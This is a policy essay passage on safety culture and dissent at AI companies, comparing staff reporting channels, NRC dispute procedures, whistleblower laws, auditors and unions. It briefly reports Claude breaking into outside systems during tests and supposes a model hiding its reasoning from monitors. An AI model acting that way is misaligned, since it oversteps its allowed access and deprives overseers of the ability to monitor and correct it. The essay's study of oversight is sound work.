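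Greater knowledge is a plausible explanation for the staff's optimism. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so the staff weren't simply exaggerating. But employees use the technology far more intensively. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Some staff had also seen unreleased models. By November one of these had helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, so the staff's optimism about AI's abilities now looks well founded.

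Selection probably contributed too, because people who expect little of AI rarely apply to build it. Selection alone would explain the whole gap only if people who expected such a discovery were about 16 times as likely as other adults to end up among the staff who responded. But Anthropic doesn't recruit from the general public, and if 70% of qualified candidates already expected the discovery, a ratio of about four would be enough.

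Persuasion could also have contributed. Employees hear their leaders forecast rapid progress, and many own shares that will be worth more if the forecasts come true. Amodei has often warned of job losses, so if persuasion had worked, staff might connect automation with unemployment more strongly than the public does. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, but the link was very similar among staff and the public, which counts slightly against persuasion.

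Anthropic could separate the explanations by surveying recruits when they accept a job and again a year later. A gap at the start would come from selection, or from what recruits had learned elsewhere. To tell whether later changes came from knowledge or persuasion, Anthropic could compare staff who work with unreleased models with colleagues who attend the same meetings but never use those models.

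Even a perfect survey of this kind would not settle the larger dispute, because the question was about what AI will be able to do. Coxon and Hubinger might well have given the same answer as the colleagues who want to build faster.

### Risk reports where everyone expects danger

A safety mission should make some concerns easier to raise. Worrying about AI is part of many people's jobs at Anthropic, so employees there have less reason to fear seeming like troublemakers. Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with a colleague who had just denounced the company, and Hubinger was still leading alignment research in late November. At OpenAI, Joshua Achiam had thought he was risking his career with a much milder remark. Anthropic also has an anonymous reporting channel and a rule against retaliation.

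Hubinger's estimate concerned a whole technology and didn't call for any specific action, so it wasn't a risk report in the sense used here. An engineer who says that a model due for release next month hides its reasoning from monitors could delay or stop the launch. Even if nobody silences her, her report may have little effect. Colleagues who hear about extinction every week may find it unremarkable, assume that such a careful company must already be dealing with the problem, or see it as another reason to build powerful AI before OpenAI does.

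Anthropic's handling of security incidents gives some cause for concern. After Claude, its AI model, broke into outside systems during tests, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence of misaligned goals. To its credit, it later retreated from that letter, and Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better. Until then, however, a researcher who thought the model's goals were part of the problem would have had to contradict what her employer had told Congress.

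Staff also have to notice a fault before they can report it. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produced. People at Anthropic may be unusually willing to speak up about faults, but they see a shrinking share of the work.

On the published evidence, Anthropic does better than Google, Palantir or OpenAI on the third test, whether staff can answer back. It is less clear whether answering back changes what the company does. The spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. If an employee's warning caused that delay, it would be better evidence of a working safety culture than executives' statements that they are afraid.

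## Rules and channels that protect dissent

An employee's warning can delay a model only if the employee notices the problem, dares to report it and reaches someone with the power to act. Each safeguard helps at only some of these stages. An anonymous hotline, for instance, does not help when the whole team believes a misleading memo.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Where it stops working |
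|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reporting | Fear of exposure | So few people know the facts that managers can guess who reported them |
| Rule against retaliation | Fear of dismissal or demotion | Colleagues shun the reporter, or managers give another reason for punishing her |
| Ban on non-disparagement agreements | Former staff can't warn anyone | Confidentiality terms still cover the details |
| Independent review panel | Managers soften or dismiss a report | Leaders reject the panel's advice |
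| Whistleblower law | The company punishes someone who goes to the authorities | The conduct is legal, or the law doesn't cover the person or the risk |
| Outside auditor | Staff have missed a danger or got used to it | The company decides what the auditor sees |
| Union | One employee has little bargaining power | The employer need not bargain over what it sells |
| Disclosure of overruled advice | Leaders reject advice without anyone knowing | The disclosure comes after the decision |

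### How a nuclear regulator handles a differing opinion

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, lets its own employees formally challenge its decisions. One challenge concerned Palo Verde, a plant in Arizona where an emergency diesel generator exploded during a test run. The licence allowed the reactor to run for up to 10 days with one of its two generators out of action. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes how the owner asked for 21 days and then for 62. The agency agreed, and staff filed what the NRC calls a differing professional opinion in response.

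The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2023) set out its process for dissent in a directive. Employees should first discuss a disagreement with their managers. While a decision is still in draft, they can formally refuse to concur with it. Once the agency has adopted a position, they can submit a differing professional opinion.

To file one, an employee describes in writing the agency's position, her own view and what could happen if the agency ignores her view. A programme manager in the enforcement office aims to screen the submission within 10 business days, and may arrange for her and the decision-maker to seek a quick solution. If they can't agree, the agency sets up a panel, normally of three people, including one from a list she may supply. The chair usually comes from another office and can never be her supervisor or her supervisor's boss. Where possible, the agency chooses panel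 members who did not help form the position she is challenging.

The panel begins by agreeing a written summary of the issues with the person who raised them. This helps prevent the problem Google employees complained about, that the company's Ask tool softened their questions. Panel members must also disregard the person's qualifications and possible motives, so an engineer known for opposing a contract should get the same hearing about a technical fault as anyone else.

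The panel interviews people, checks records and reports to the head of the office responsible for the issue. This official can reject the panel's advice but must give the employee a decision with reasons. The employee can then appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to its commissioners, but contractors cannot appeal. The panel's members are outside the employee's reporting line, but the head of the office that took the disputed position may make the first decision, and may also be her own director. She may therefore have to appeal to get a decision from someone with less at stake.

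An employee who fears exposure can ask a manager to submit the opinion for her and relay the panel's questions. The agency doesn't accept fully anonymous opinions in this process and may send them to its investigators instead. This rule is sensible because a panel can't easily settle a technical dispute with someone it can't question, but it means the employee has to find a manager she trusts.

### The cost of a slow answer

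Until 2026 the agency aimed to decide within 135 business days, or about six months, and to settle any appeal within another 77. A decision that slow would have come long after Palo Verde's 62 days ended. It would also be too slow for most AI companies. At OpenAI, David Robinson wrote a safety report for a new launch about every three and a half months.

In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut its target for reviewing formal staff disputes to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff now use a screening tool to rank each dispute by safety importance, and reviewers are to work on nothing else until they finish. The agency has about 10 or fewer formal disputes a year. Mike King, its top manager, said many of them were "not all that safety significant". Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on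 Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) similarly argues that the agency should hear differing views without letting them become a disproportionate burden.

Before the change, the agency tried the faster timetable on two cases, which took 7.5 business days on average. Both concerned draft positions, so they are weak evidence that a panel can properly investigate an adopted position in 21 days. The target for the panel's report alone used to be 75 days. Screening also requires someone to judge how important a concern is before anyone has investigated it. Before the Challenger launch, a screener who relied on NASA's records would have ranked an objection about the O-rings too low.

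### The regulator's record on retaliation

A fair procedure doesn't stop colleagues or managers from punishing the person who uses it. Government Executive (2014) reported on a survey of NRC employees who had filed formal objections. A quarter said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them afterwards, and only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

The agency's own study of reprisals, released with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), had more mixed findings. The inspector general confirmed that several employees had received lower performance ratings right after objecting, but couldn't establish that the objections were the cause. In a 2015 survey, 77% of staff thought it was safe to speak up, compared with 45% in 1998. But about a third thought that the formal processes harmed the careers of people who used them,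 and about half didn't know whether they did. Roughly 15% said they wouldn't use the processes, and 82% of them said they feared negative consequences.

The study's working group could find only about five reports of reprisal in three years, although many people who had used the processes said in surveys that they had suffered for it. The study suggests that employees may not report retaliation because they fear more of it. A low number of retaliation complaints is therefore weak evidence that staff feel safe. The agency had no specific procedure for investigating reprisals over safety concerns. Its harassment policy covered characteristics such as race and sex, and some staff mistakenly thought it covered dissent too.

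The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that the data in its reprisal study didn't show reprisals to be pervasive. Dave Lochbaum, a nuclear safety campaigner, obtained the study through a public records request and, in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), treated it as proof that staff were afraid to speak. Congress required the NRC to account for its follow-up, which it did in its *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*. The NRC has since adopted a policy for handling retaliation claims. An AI company would likewise need someone to investigate retaliation, as well as a panel to settle technical disputes.

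The NRC also polices retaliation at the companies it regulates. The NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns* describes a policy that nuclear workers should be free to take a concern to their managers or to the agency, whether or not it has merit. The NRC (2026) told Holtec, a nuclear company, in a "chilling effect letter" that an inspection had found a chilled work environment, but no American regulator inspects AI companies for such conditions.

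### What AI developers promise in writing

AI developers have published much thinner commitments. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to provide a way to take reports about the executive in charge of the policy to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly.

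OpenAI and Microsoft also allow anonymous reports and forbid retaliation, and OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. xAI's framework is narrower, and promises protection to employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Google forbids retaliation too, but Sofia Liguori, the engineer who left DeepMind in October, says she is never allowed to criticise the company. If she is right, Google's exit terms may be stricter than Anthropic's.

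These promises mostly cover how the company receives reports. They don't commit the company to the NRC's later steps, such as an independent panel, a decision with reasons and an appeal. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues that a dissent channel should resolve concerns as well as receive them. In its plan for a hypothetical government AI project, a surrogate would represent dissenters to keep them anonymous. Technical staff could also trigger an emergency pause. They would have to report dangerous capabilities well before those capabilities justified a pause, so that leaders had time to respond.

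In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' written commitments against 65 criteria. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic scored much higher for speak-up culture, at 90%, than it did overall. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve considerably by adopting their rivals' practices.

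The researchers also found that companies had weakened some commitments without clearly justifying the change. Since those ratings, Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and OpenAI has added reviews before release. But neither company has described an independent appeal process for an employee whose objection fails.

### What whistleblower laws cover

Laws can turn some of these promises into duties. The main ones differ most in whom they protect.

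| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | Injunctions and legal fees |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027, with the state's existing labour law | Current and former employees, and many contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reinstatement, back pay and sometimes punitive damages |
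| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and people who help them | Breaches of the AI Act | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security flaws that could allow theft of the technology, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

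SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of harm, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

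Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and pass reports to directors at least quarterly. They must publish a justification whenever they materially change their safety framework. The state can fine them up to $1 million for breaking the framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what would count as a breach. The fine makes written promises somewhat enforceable, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

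The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower section, so New York employees have to rely on the state's general law. The EU directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The American bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Suppose an engineer in California works on translation for Gemini. She writes to the state's attorney general that Google's Pentagon contract is wrong because the military could use the model to help choose targets, and Google demotes her. SB 53 doesn't protect her, because managing safety risks isn't her job and because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. New York law wouldn't protect her if she worked there, since she has identified neither a breach of law nor a specific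 danger to the public. If she worked in Paris, the EU's AI Act wouldn't help, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The federal bill wouldn't protect her either.

If she reported instead that nobody was checking the model for deception on a sealed military network, as Alex Turner feared at Google, she would have a better claim under the federal bill. She would still need to show that the danger was substantial and specific, which is difficult if she can't see the network.

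Lawmakers have some reason not to protect moral dissent. Elected governments decide which military work is legal, and a company needs to be able to assign staff to that work. But a law could protect employees who object internally to a lawful contract without giving them a veto over it.

SB 53 also protects reports only if they are made to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, is none of these. The Act therefore probably would not have protected Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR before his dismissal from OpenAI, even if he had been reporting a catastrophic risk.

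### Auditors who work like staff

An outside auditor can find a danger that employees have missed or come to accept, as METR and Redwood Research did when they found unmonitored training runs at OpenAI. An auditor with the employee-like access that Sam Altman has promised evaluators could read internal discussions, question engineers privately and notice that a safety case omits a failed test.

The arrangement still depends on the company, which can restrict the auditor's access, redact findings or end the work. It also depends on employees still being willing to talk to auditors after the dismissals at OpenAI. A contract could reduce the company's control by letting the auditor choose whom to interview and requiring the company to explain to staff any decision to end the audit early.

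Each auditor with access to a model is another person a spy could target, and engineers have to spend time answering auditors' questions. Auditors who stay for years may also adopt the company's assumptions. Even a good auditor usually can't stop a launch. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or reject new training runs.

### The union effort at Google DeepMind

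DeepMind's British staff voted in May 2026 to unionise over military contracts. An employee acting alone has few ways to protest short of resigning, as Liguori did. A union can raise an objection on behalf of many people without naming them, and can send someone to support a member at a disciplinary hearing.

British law gives a union much less influence over what the company sells. If an employer refuses to recognise a union, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order recognition if enough staff support it. But compulsory recognition covers bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. The law also protects strikes only in disputes about matters such as jobs and working conditions, so a strike whose sole aim was to end a Pentagon contract would be legally risky.

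Google could agree to discuss more than the law requires. Staff might have their best chance with a request about their own work, such as a right to refuse military projects without penalty. This right would protect objectors but might weaken safety on those projects, because the people most likely to look for faults would be working elsewhere. A union also has to represent members who support the contracts or care more about pay.

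### Turner's review body

Turner's proposal dealt directly with moral dissent over lawful contracts. He wanted a group of seven senior employees to review Google's military AI deals and advise the chief scientist and the chief executive in private. Leaders could overrule the group, but a yearly report to all the company's AI staff would disclose any such decision. To dissolve the group, leaders would have to give notice and disclose any unresolved breaches it had found. He later published a version for other companies, *A red line and oversight framework for government AI*.

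Turner tried to make the plan easier for its likely opponents to accept. The cloud division, which sells to the Pentagon, would hold two of the review body's seven seats. Members would stand aside only from deals they had worked on, and a review could delay a contract by no more than 10 days. Legal privilege would protect the body's deliberations.

These concessions also limit what staff would learn. A contract signed in April might not appear in the yearly report until the following spring, by which time the military would already be using the model. Privilege could hide the reasons for the advice. Turner could have reduced the delay by requiring leaders to tell staff about an overruling within 30 days, even if the details had to stay secret.

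The body would also depend heavily on the chief scientist, who would appoint its members. Turner suggested that Jeff Dean, who then held the post, should lead it, but Dean didn't take up the idea and has since left Google. If a successor appointed only agreeable people, the yearly report might show no overrulings, and employees couldn't tell whether leaders had followed good advice or had made sure that nobody gave them advice they disliked.

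### Measuring safety culture without relying on the company's word

A company's messages can raise the scores on its own staff survey without making anyone safer, so an outside body should run the survey anonymously. The inspector general of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for example, hired a consultancy to run its survey. The questions should be about events, such as whether someone has held back a safety concern in the past year. Despite its surveys, the NRC had never asked all its staff whether they had experienced reprisal themselves.

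The surveyor should also report how many people didn't answer. Suppose 600 of 1,000 employees respond and 480 of them say it is safe to speak up. The company could announce 80%, but the share of all employees who think so could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, depending on the views of the 400 who didn't respond. Outside surveys cost money and take staff time, and people tire of them if nothing changes. Response rates at the NRC had fallen by 2018, which the agency thought might reflect dissatisfaction with how managers had handled earlier results. In a small team, even an anonymous answer can identify the person who gave it.

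A company will find it harder to overstate how quickly it answers reports, because each report and each answer has a date. But an average can hide a long delay. If a company answers nine minor reports in two days each and a serious one in 200 days, its median response time is two days and its mean is almost 22. Neither figure reveals the 200-day wait. Companies should therefore publish their longest waits for serious reports and let an outsider check how they decided which were serious.

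Managers under pressure to answer quickly may send empty replies or talk employees into withdrawing reports. To detect this, an auditor could ask a sample of the people who reported whether the answer dealt with their concern, but that takes time and gives the auditor access to confidential files. Thorough investigations take longer, so a company judged on response times may look worse than a less careful one.

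When an organization publishes its decisions to overrule dissent, people outside the reporting line can judge them. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for every formal dissent on 27 sets of rule changes and management's response to each. Staff may spot a weakness in a new rule long before an accident reveals it, and the responses would show whether managers had addressed their concern.

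An AI company would have more to lose by publishing such a record. It could reveal trade secrets or expose an unfixed fault to attackers, and plaintiffs could use it in court if the rejected warning proved right. Leaders might then settle disputes in conversation to avoid creating a record. Publication could also identify the person who dissented. So few NRC employees had filed objections that the agency blacked out their survey results to protect them. At an AI company, colleagues could often guess who had written a technical warning. The company would need the dissenter's consent before publishing the details, and she might reasonably refuse.
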